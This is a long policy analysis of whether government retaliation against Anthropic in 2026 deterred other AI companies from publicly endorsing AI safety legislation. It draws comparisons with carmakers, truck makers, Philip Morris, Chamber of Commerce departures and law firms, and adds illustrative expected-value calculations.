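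OpenAI also talked much less about danger. The Financial Times counted words in official statements, social media posts and articles by the two companies and their chief executives in 2026. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. The count covers only one year, so it can't show whether OpenAI talked about risk more often before October 2025, which would be better evidence of fear, or had always sounded more optimistic.

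The strongest sign of deterrence concerns product launches. Four days after the export controls of June 2026, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum said that such interventions had a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model (Roytburg, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 16 June 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies had learned that refusing a direct request about a model was dangerous, but officials had not asked OpenAI to stop supporting state laws.

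### The open-weights letter

Anthropic looked most isolated in July 2026, during an argument over open-weight models. Parts of the administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese ones. Officials had discussed cutting off several Chinese developers from American technology, and requiring US companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Other officials stopped these plans because they feared harm to innovation, according to a 20 July Axios report summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

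Four days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Anthropic's most powerful partner, and 1789 Capital, the fund that had refused to invest in Anthropic because the company supported regulation.

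The signatories argued that open models widen access to AI, create competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that a developer cannot recall a model after release. But they said that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws more easily in an open model. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

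Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and agreed that such models increase access and competition. He disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that AI might help an attacker produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine programme would take years. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

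The letter could be a sign that the political costs deter other AI companies. Sacks was accusing the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". By signing, Google and OpenAI distanced themselves from that accusation and left Anthropic to answer it. They signed late, which suggests that they noticed how their absence looked, although they may have just needed a few days to approve the text.

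But signing did not amount to opposing safety regulation. The letter contains nothing against published safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, and Lehane later cited OpenAI's signature in the same essay in which he asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. The signatories were also arguing against restrictions that some of the government's own officials had proposed, so they were not simply deferring to the government. The companies had commercial reasons to sign too. Nvidia sells chips to a wide range of customers who run AI models, and Google and OpenAI had released open models.

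Axios attributes part of Anthropic's isolation to style, noting that it confronts people openly more readily than OpenAI does, even when the two companies hold similar views. On the day of the letter, Emil Michael of the Pentagon said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter" than Anthropic. Yet Anthropic was still the most valuable startup in the world, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*. A rival could conclude that isolation is unpleasant but bearable, at least for a company whose products sell as well as Anthropic's did.

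### Support for Anthropic and for predictable rules

Anthropic had support from others in the AI industry during the Pentagon dispute. Google and OpenAI staff signed the letter, and employees of major AI companies, trade groups that had fought SB 53 and a policy specialist at OpenAI also took its side. If the punishment had terrified the industry, fewer people would probably have been willing to criticise the punishment.

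This evidence has limits. An employee who signs a letter does not risk the company's contracts as an official endorsement might, and a company that objects through a trade group risks little. The supporters were also defending suppliers against the government, a cause that is popular among businesses and takes less courage than supporting a law that would bind them.

By June 2026 some executives wanted formal rules because informal ones had proved worse. After the export controls on Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6, executives at frontier companies told Politico that Trump's improvised oversight did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Many technology donors had backed Trump in 2024 because they expected him to leave AI alone.

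The government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI therefore gave companies a reason to keep quiet about a law, by making officials look more dangerous. But it also made a written law more valuable to them, because a company can plan for published tests and deadlines but not for a phone call that gives it 90 minutes. If that raised the benefit of endorsing the law in the earlier example from $50 million to $150 million, the company would endorse it unless it thought the chance of punishment was above 7.5%.

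Executives can want predictable rules without endorsing any particular bill, and the main federal proposal had little support. On 4 June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thinks its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful as written.

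OpenAI called the draft a productive step. This praise is weak evidence of independence, because large companies had long requested a federal law that cancels state laws.

### OpenAI's endorsements in Illinois and California

SB 315 is a much better test. It resembles SB 53 but also requires an independent auditor to check every year whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, a requirement that Wiener had dropped in California. The auditor does not judge whether the frameworks are good.

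Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 in May 2026. The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May. According to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026), legislators acted "in defiance of" a warning from the Trump administration that states should wait for a national framework.

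The trade groups opposed the bill throughout. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. After the vote, CCIA, in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill because of its audit rules. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, made the same request on behalf of NetChoice, another technology trade group, but offered to accept the removal of one subsection instead. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

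Three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, OpenAI supported a bill stricter than SB 53, against the wishes of the trade groups and the White House. This is hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent effect on OpenAI. The company's security scandal cannot explain the decision, because OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face attack until July.

Two facts weaken the conclusion. Anthropic says it was the first AI company to support SB 315, so OpenAI was never the only one and officials could not single it out. OpenAI also did not support strict regulation in general. In April it had backed SB 3444, another Illinois bill, which would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed that bill. Amendments to SB 315 made clear that it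 created no civil liability, which presumably made it easier for OpenAI to accept.

OpenAI went further in August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In a LinkedIn post, it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and testing and have stronger cybersecurity throughout. It said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

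Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also protect OpenAI by burdening smaller developers. In 2025 OpenAI had warned California that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic therefore now applied at least as well to OpenAI, which still made the proposal.

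On 9 September Lehane announced support for four more California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 dealt with independent safety assessors and AI auditors, SB 1119 with children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 with the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He wrote that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor. Anthropic, by contrast, had endorsed SB 53 five days before the legislature's final vote.

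OpenAI also took care not to antagonise the White House. In his July essay, Lehane thanked the administration for its work on testing and credited Trump with strengthening the federal testing body that Biden had created. He told states to leave national security to the federal government and criticised a "performative or virtue signaling approach" to safety. A company that fears punishment may still endorse the bill but choose its words and allies more carefully.

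### Leaders who asked for a slowdown

Support for slowing AI development spread across the industry in the same months. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did Amodei and Clark (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

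Altman moved in the same direction. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause its model training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also discussed the tools this would require with the White House. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes him as trying to take both sides, because OpenAI was also supporting open models.

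In September Altman, Hassabis and Musk all called for slower development, a larger demand than anything in SB 53. Trump had insulted Amodei many times by then, but the insults evidently did not silence them. But the calls burdened them less than a bill would have, because a chief executive who says that the industry should slow down accepts no duty, deadline or fine. Each could also expect to attract less of the government's anger because several leaders were saying the same thing. Trump did single out Amodei, so the others may have been relying on Anthropic to take the blame.

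Officials had also changed their minds. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. For months before that, the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. Once officials were worried too, a company risked less by agreeing with them. OpenAI's endorsements may therefore reflect a weaker threat, in which case they are little evidence of how OpenAI would have behaved in late 2025.

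### Why silence proves little

Google, Microsoft and Meta fought SB 1047 in 2024, when Biden was president and nobody in Washington was punishing Anthropic. Their failure to endorse SB 315 two years later was predictable from those earlier positions, so it isn't evidence that the political costs discouraged them.

Such silence is weak evidence that a company fears punishment. As a rough illustration, suppose Google had a 95% chance of staying silent on SB 315 if it did not fear punishment and a 99% chance if it did. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Google was afraid would raise that estimate only to 51% after seeing it stay silent. An endorsement would have been five times as likely without fear as with it, so it would have lowered the estimate from 50% to about 17%.

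The most useful company to study is one that was willing to support regulation and then stopped. xAI comes closest, because Musk supported SB 1047 and the company then took no public stance on SB 53. But xAI had stopped commenting on state bills before officials attacked Anthropic in October 2025, and by then Musk had a complicated relationship with Trump. OpenAI, which has the fullest record, became more supportive of regulation after the punishments.

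The pattern also doesn't fit the prediction about federal contracts well. Under that prediction, Meta should have been freer to speak than OpenAI, which had a Pentagon agreement, but Meta has no documented endorsement and OpenAI has many. Each company's view of regulation and any recent embarrassment over its models seem to have mattered more than its government sales. With so few companies, though, a real effect of contracts would be easy to miss.

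On the available evidence, political costs probably do little to deter OpenAI from endorsing safety regulation, and their effect on the other four companies is unknown. All of the evidence is about large companies. A startup that depends on one federal customer, or that must raise money every few months, could have dropped an endorsement without anyone outside the company noticing.

### What would count as proof

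The clearest proof would be a company's own record of the decision, such as a memo showing that managers rejected their lobbyists' advice to endorse a bill because of what happened to Anthropic. Companies rarely publish such documents, but courts can order companies to produce them. The antitrust suit over the calls for a slowdown might make some public if it reaches discovery.

The evidence would be almost as good if a company promised to support a bill and then publicly withdrew that support after February 2026, even though the bill had not become stricter. None of the five is known to have done this. Interviews with policy staff would be less reliable, because fear is a more flattering explanation for silence than unwillingness to comply.

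Researchers could also compare many companies before and after the Pentagon's action. If the endorsement rate for similar bills fell from 20% to 5% among large federal contractors but only from 30% to 28% among other AI companies, the 13-point larger drop among contractors would be good evidence of deterrence. Researchers would need dozens of companies and bills, and would have to account for changes in the bills, since a contractor might object to SB 315's audits without fearing retaliation.

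If a company with large federal contracts were the first to endorse a bill that the White House opposed, that would be good evidence that the political costs are not a strong deterrent. OpenAI came close to doing this with SB 315.

### After the November 2026 election

The Democratic victory in Congress should lower the chance of punishment somewhat. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and question officials who single out a company. But until January 2029, Trump will still run the agencies that acted against Anthropic, so a company afraid of losing federal contracts has only a little less to fear.

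Staying silent may become riskier. Democrats could use the same investigative powers on companies that resist safety rules, and the election showed that opponents of regulation can lose. In the first example, if staying silent carried a 1% chance of the same $2 billion loss, endorsing would avoid an expected loss of $20 million in addition to bringing its $50 million benefit. The company would then endorse unless it thought the chance of being punished for it was above 3.5%, up from 2.5% before.

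The effect on the benefit could be positive or negative. A company has more reason to support a federal bill when Congress might pass one, because supporters often help shape the details. But if a bill is likely to pass anyway, one more endorsement changes less. If the endorsement raised the chance of passage by two percentage points instead of ten, it would be worth only $10 million in the example, and even a 0.5% risk would cancel the benefit.

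Trump's signature would probably still be necessary, since Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The most likely compromise is a set of national safety rules that replaces state laws. Google and Meta already preferred federal rules, so endorsing this compromise would not show that they had stopped fearing the political costs of supporting regulation.

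## Companies in other industries that broke ranks over regulation

Officials began attacking Anthropic only in October 2025, so there has been little time to see whether its example scared other AI companies. Other industries have longer records, and the carmakers' record spans two changes of president. The changes matter because a company that keeps quiet out of fear should change its behaviour once the threat goes away, while one that dislikes a rule will go on opposing it.

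### The carmakers' agreement with California

The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets California set stricter vehicle rules than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Thirteen other states were following California's rules in 2019. President Obama's standards would have required new cars to average about 54 miles per gallon by 2025, and the Trump administration planned to cut that to about 37. Carmakers feared they would have to build one range of cars for California and those states and another for the rest of the country.

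In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, which had about 30% of the American market, reached a compromise with California. Their cars would average 51 miles per gallon nationwide by 2026. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, presented this as a voluntary alternative for the whole country in *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*.

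The White House had not expected the deal. A senior adviser summoned Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and General Motors (GM) and pressed them to support the president's plan (Davenport and Tabuchi, *Trump’s Rollback of Auto Pollution Rules Shows Signs of Disarray*, 2019). The pressure failed at first. Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join California, which Governor Newsom confirmed on 20 August, according to Axios' *Big Auto's rupture with Trump* (2019). Executives at one of the three summoned companies also said they would ignore Trump's plan and follow the stricter federal standards for at least four years, according to EnviroPolitics. With Mercedes-Benz and that company included, the companies defying Trump would have accounted for more than 40% of car sales.

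On 21 August Trump complained on Twitter that car executives "don't want to fight California regulators". The next day the Justice Department's Antitrust Division opened an inquiry into whether the four companies had illegally agreed with one another to limit what they sold. The press reported the inquiry on 6 September, the same day the EPA and the Transportation Department wrote to California that the deal appeared to conflict with federal law.

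### Whether the inquiry was retaliation

John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, told Congress that the inquiry was improper. According to *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), political leaders ordered it the day after the tweets, had policy staff write the opening memo, and pressed on when the enforcement lawyers asked for time to study the law. Many of his colleagues saw strong defences in the states' wide freedom to regulate and in the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects companies that lobby a government together. In the autumn each carmaker stated that it had made a separate agreement with California, which removed the basis for the case. The division's leaders then told staff to examine California's decision to buy state vehicles only from companies that followed its rules, although the state bought fewer than 2,700 a year.

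The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers Investigation* (2024) reached a milder conclusion, finding too little evidence of improper political influence to justify a fuller review. It established that officials had discussed the agreement on 30 July and that by 6 August career lawyers had drafted a memo concluding that it was potentially unlawful. Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, returned from several weeks of travel on 21 August, and witnesses attributed the sudden hurry to his impatience.

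This timeline makes it unlikely that the tweets started the inquiry, but it doesn't explain why officials were interested. Notes from a meeting on 2 August record that the deputy attorney general had asked, while discussing the legal fight with California, whether there were "opportunities" to accuse the carmakers of restraining trade. An environmental lawyer in the department later urged the division by email to move faster and complained that opponents wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President". Antitrust officials disowned the email. The lawyer declined an interview, which the inspector general had no power to compel. Some officials clearly wanted to use antitrust law against companies that had crossed the president, even if the division also had a real legal question to examine.

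The inquiry placed little burden on the four companies, which attended meetings and answered a one-question subpoena. *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that the division closed the case in January 2020 and that the companies learned of this on 7 February.

An inquiry can do much more damage than this. Elias also described the division's 2019 review of a merger that staff thought posed no significant threat to competition, between the cannabis companies MedMen and PharmaCann. The companies had to hand over 1.3 million documents, and their merger collapsed even though the division took no action. MedMen's share price fell by about a third during the review, though cannabis shares generally did badly that year.

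### Which carmakers held back

Mercedes probably stayed out of California's emissions pact because the Justice Department was investigating the carmakers that had joined. The German government warned the company not to join after learning of the inquiry, according to a New York Times report republished as Pulse Uganda's *Justice Department Investigates California Emissions Pact That Embarrassed Trump*. The claim rests on one anonymous source, and Trump's threat of tariffs on European cars gave Germany another reason for caution. But Newsom had named Mercedes as a recruit before the inquiry opened, and the company did not sign when California completed the agreements a year later. No other carmaker is known to have dropped a plan to join because of the inquiry, though some said they feared retribution from the administration.

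In late October 2019 GM, Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and ten smaller carmakers joined a lawsuit on the government's side to support ending California's power to set its own emissions standards. Before they joined, Andrew Olmem, a policy aide to Trump, had been pressing car companies by telephone, sometimes with Justice Department officials on the line, Davenport and Tabuchi (2019) reported in *White House Pressed Car Makers to Join Its Fight Over California Emissions Rules*. The head of California's regulator said, in a passage republished by SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, that many of the companies had previously told the state they would not take a stand. The Justice Department had an ordinary reason to be on the calls, because it was defending the government in court, but it was also investigating four of the companies' rivals at the time.

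All three companies summoned in July were now on the government's side, including the one that had planned to ignore Trump's rules. That company may have changed its position less than it seems, because it could argue against California's authority in court and still build cleaner cars. Companies that sided with the president also risked a backlash, as shareholder and environmental groups started or considered pressure campaigns against them, according to Axios' *Trump's war with California leaves automakers with nowhere to hide* (2019).

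### After the inquiry and the 2020 election

None of the four original companies withdrew. When the inquiry closed, Margo Oge, a former EPA official, told E&E News that it had been meant to intimidate and that more carmakers might now join. Volvo then joined, and in August 2020, while Trump was still president, California completed separate contracts with Volvo and the original four, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*. Signing separately made it harder to accuse the companies of agreeing with one another. GM, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota stayed out, according to IndustryWeek's *California and Automakers Finalize Emission Rules after Federal Challenge* (2020).

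More companies changed sides after the election than after the inquiry closed. KQED reported that GM left the lawsuit on 23 November 2020, about two weeks after news organisations called the presidency for Joe Biden, and that Biden's incoming chief of staff publicly welcomed the decision. Nissan followed in early December, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler in early February 2021. Biden's administration restored California's authority in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that Stellantis, which by then included Fiat Chrysler, agreed in March 2024 to follow California's rules. California had earlier refused to let Stellantis join the 2019 deal.

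Fear of Trump could explain these reversals, but the companies may also have calculated that, once Biden had won, defending Trump's rules would lose them goodwill over a policy that would soon disappear. Lincoln Daily News' *Several automakers back Trump in two other California vehicle emissions suits* pointed out at the time that the companies accepted this risk when they intervened. Volvo's decision is better evidence that the inquiry had held companies back, though it is only one company, because it signed after the inquiry had closed but before the government changed.

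By 2026 carmakers were again arguing against strict rules. In June they asked a court not to reinstate Biden's climate standards, warning that they would otherwise have to take "drastic actions" such as restricting sales of petrol cars (Guillén, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, 2026). That September California won a preliminary injunction against a new federal attempt to undermine four of its waivers (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

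### The truck makers

The second Trump administration used a similar antitrust argument against truck makers, with much more success. In 2023 the four companies that make about 99% of America's heavy trucks had signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California. They promised to meet California's truck rules even if a court found that the state lacked authority to impose them.

The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) says the inquiry ended with the companies declaring in writing that the partnership was unenforceable. They also promised never to sign another state agreement that let competitors enforce limits on output or emissions against one another, or that bound them to rules the state could not legally impose. The FTC also announced that their trade association had agreed not to negotiate such deals for its members.

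The truck makers were in a weaker legal position than the carmakers, because they had all signed a single document and controlled nearly the whole market. Congress and Trump had also cancelled the waivers behind California's rules two months earlier. The companies seem to have given up the deal willingly, since they sued California that same week to escape its rules, so their retreat is poor evidence of fear. But their promises will still bind them when Trump leaves office, whereas the inquiry into the carmakers left no lasting restriction.

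### Philip Morris and the cigarette makers

Philip Morris broke with the tobacco industry by supporting federal regulation for years, and is not known to have suffered any official punishment for it. In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, by 307 votes to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate, according to CSP Daily News. Philip Morris sold 50.4% of US cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*.

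Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it the "most anti-competitive bill" in decades, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article on Philip Morris's motives, reports that a tobacco health expert suggested renaming an earlier version the "Marlboro Protection Act".

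Philip Morris's rivals had a stronger case than Anthropic's critics had over SB 53. The tobacco law restricted advertising and made most new products subject to FDA review. A small company needs advertising and new products to win smokers away from Marlboro, while the market leader mainly has to keep its existing customers. Ten years later Philip Morris still sold about half the country's cigarettes, as its rivals had predicted, though smokers rarely change brands anyway.

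Philip Morris also wanted a better reputation. A lawyer for its parent company, Altria, said supporting the bill would help establish Philip Morris as the "most responsible" cigarette maker. The company had long considered cooperating. In 1999, while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court, an internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

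President George W. Bush's administration threatened to veto the bill in 2008, but it is not known to have acted against Philip Morris for supporting it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) notes that Obama's administration strongly supported the bill. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard therefore had no reason to fear retaliation from the administration for endorsing it in 2009, but they still refused because they expected the law to hurt them.

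### The departures from the Chamber of Commerce

Several companies left the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, over climate policy in 2009. In June the House narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The Chamber opposed the bill, and in August a Chamber official called for a public trial of climate science, comparing it to the 1925 Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution. The power companies PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon announced in September that they were leaving, and Apple followed in October. Nike resigned from the Chamber's board but remained a member.

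Like Philip Morris, some of these companies stood to gain from the regulation. Exelon owned the country's largest group of nuclear power stations, which would have become more profitable if coal plants had to pay for their emissions. Apple had less money at stake, and it had to consider its reputation with customers.

The companies that left the Chamber of Commerce over climate change had little reason to fear the federal government, because the Obama administration wanted the climate bill. None is known to have suffered retaliation, though the Chamber's president wrote a letter criticising Apple's decision. Only a handful of companies left. General Electric and Johnson & Johnson also disagreed with the Chamber about climate change but stayed. Most companies need a trade group for many issues and will put up with its position on one of them. Much of the silence among AI companies could have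 the same cause.

### The law firms

Trump's 2025 orders against law firms are a useful comparison because many similar firms faced the same threat within a few weeks and chose different responses. Trump objected to the firms' clients, their diversity programmes and lawyers who had investigated him or worked for Democrats. The orders were unrelated to support for regulation.

In March and April 2025 Trump issued orders against Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings, moved to suspend their lawyers' security clearances, and directed agencies to make government contractors disclose any business with the firms. The disclosure requirement was the most dangerous, because it gave clients a reason to leave. Perkins Coie's 15 largest clients all had or sought government contracts, and they provided nearly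 a quarter of its revenue.

Paul Weiss settled within a week by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Its chairman told staff that the order could have destroyed the firm and that competitors were already trying to take its clients. Eight more firms then made similar deals, although Trump had not issued orders against any of them, which brought the total to $940 million.

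Six of the eight were under direct pressure themselves, having received letters from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, questioning their diversity programmes. The commission sent twenty such letters. Of the recipients, six made deals with Trump, two sued over orders against them, and the other twelve did neither and kept quiet.

The other four firms that Trump had named in orders all sued, and all won in the trial courts by the end of June 2025. The government appealed. A judge had temporarily blocked much of the Perkins Coie order on 12 March, before any firm settled, so the firms that made deals knew that a court might protect them, but winning in court could not guarantee that nervous clients would stay.

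More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the 20 with the highest revenue did. The largest firms generally had more to lose, since many of them earn their money from mergers that need federal approval. The firms that fought relied more on courtroom work, where a reputation for standing up to the government can attract clients. But the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or planned to give more to firms that had fought.

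### What the studies measure

Economists usually measure the damage from a political attack with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what it would probably have been without the attack. They first estimate how the shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return on the day is then

AR = R − (α + βM)

where R is the actual return on the shares, M is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe the shares' usual behaviour. If α is zero, β is 1.2, the market rises by 1% and the shares fall by 1%, the abnormal return is −2.2%.

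In *Trump Tweets and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2017), Born, Myers and Clark applied this method to ten listed companies that Trump mentioned on Twitter between his 2016 election and his inauguration. Critical tweets lowered share prices that day and favourable ones raised them, but within five trading days the effect was no longer statistically significant. In *Under His Thumb* (2020), Brans and Scholtens studied tweets from his presidency and found that strongly negative ones reduced a company's market value in the short term, while supportive ones had no significant effect.

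A sample of ten companies can reveal only large effects. If each company's shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the average for ten companies has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so an effect smaller than about 1.2% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Over five days the threshold rises to about 2.8%, so a lasting loss of 1% or 2% could look as if it had faded.

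*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compared the federal contracts of large listed American companies before and after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. Companies with directors connected to the winning party gained contracts, and those with directors connected to the losing party lost them. The paper describes both changes as large. This suggests that politics affects who gets government work, but the companies had not been attacked for anything they said. None of the three studies measured whether other companies spoke out less.

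### How far the cases apply to AI

| Case | The administration's view of the regulation | What federal officials did | How other companies responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, 2019–20 | Opposed | Antitrust inquiry and direct pressure | Mercedes stayed out; thirteen backed the government; Volvo joined after the inquiry closed |
| Truck makers, 2025 | Opposed | Antitrust inquiry | All four signers disowned the deal |
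| Philip Morris, 2008–09 | Bush opposed, Obama supported | No known punishment | Main rivals fought the bill |
| Chamber of Commerce, 2009 | Supported | No known punishment | A handful left; most stayed |
| Law firms, 2025 | No regulation at issue | Orders against five firms | Nine made deals, four sued, most kept quiet |

The carmakers' case is the closest to SB 53, because companies sided with California against a federal government that wanted weaker rules. But unlike a company that only endorses a bill, the carmakers agreed to limit what they would sell, which gave antitrust officials something to investigate. Officials who want to punish a company for an endorsement have to find another reason, such as a contract dispute or a security flaw.

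There are also fewer frontier developers than carmakers or large law firms. Officials can easily keep track of five companies, so a single endorsement stands out. The four carmakers protected one another to some extent by acting together, and their 30% share of the market made them hard to isolate. Anthropic had no such allies when it endorsed SB 53, though OpenAI joined it in supporting the Illinois bill.

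Carmakers sell mostly to the public, so the first Trump administration put pressure on them through regulation and the courts. The law firms' experience is a better guide to the effects of threatening a company's government business. Like Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's suppliers, the order to disclose clients gave third parties a reason to leave. If officials made such a threat against a company for endorsing a bill, the law firms' experience suggests that several rivals would try to settle with officials before being threatened themselves.

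The length of a presidential term also matters more in AI than in the car industry. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and the California agreement ran until 2026, well past the 2020 election. GM could support Trump in court in October 2019 and change sides 13 months later without redesigning its cars. An AI company that stopped publicly supporting regulation after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026 would wait almost three years for a new president. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and states are already passing safety laws, so by January 2029 legislators may have written many of the main rules without that company's support.

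## What an endorsement gains and how much its costs should count

Whether Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did good depends on how much it helped the law pass, compared with how much the hostility that followed discouraged other companies from supporting later bills. Most of Anthropic's own losses matter little to the public. If an agency replaces Claude with a rival's model, for example, the rival gains roughly what Anthropic loses. The losses matter mainly if they make other companies keep quiet about the next bill, or if they deprive Anthropic of influence it would have used well.

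### What the endorsement added to SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill late, after the Senate had passed a version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025 (California Legislature, 2025). The bill was much smaller in May, so that vote is weaker evidence of support than the margin suggests. In a podcast interview, Wiener said he started with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025). He added other parts after the governor's working group had reported.

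According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the full bill by 59 votes to 7 four days after the endorsement, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8 the next day. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. The endorsement could have decided the result in the legislature only if it won over at least 19 Assembly members or nine senators in less than a week, which one company's statement is very unlikely to have done.

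Newsom was the bigger obstacle, since he had vetoed SB 1047. KQED thought at the time that Anthropic's support might help convince him. A governor afraid of harming the AI industry could now point to a leading company that wanted the law. When he signed it, Newsom said it protected communities while ensuring that the industry "continues to thrive" (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*).

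But Newsom had stronger reasons to sign. The bill followed the advice of experts he had chosen himself, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that the governor's office helped shape the text. The bill was also milder than SB 1047. Wiener said in the podcast that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law. He told TechCrunch that the large developers who did not support the new bill were no longer "at war" with it. Public opinion probably mattered less, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though, according to Wiener, polls had shown nearly 80% of Californians in favour of it.

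On the day of the endorsement, Wiener called Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of responsible innovation. He had good reason to be generous, since Anthropic was the only frontier developer on his side and he still needed the governor's signature. Six weeks later, in the podcast, he described at length how the bill had succeeded where SB 1047 failed. He credited the working group and the change from liability to transparency, and did not mention the endorsement.

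Anthropic may have contributed more in private than through its public statement, by helping to write a text that its rivals could tolerate. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes Wiener's spokesman as saying that the company had given "technical assistance", and Jack Clark said it had helped to "bring industry to the table". A company can do this without endorsing anything, and so with much less political risk.

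The endorsement therefore probably raised the bill's chance of becoming law by a few percentage points at most. Some later endorsements must have added even less. OpenAI announced its support for California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the same day Newsom signed both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### When a costly endorsement is more believable

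Politicians have to decide how much to treat a company's support as evidence that a bill is good. Support is weak evidence if the company loses nothing by giving it. A company that expects to suffer for endorsing a bill is more believable, because it would seldom accept the loss unless it thought the bill worthwhile.

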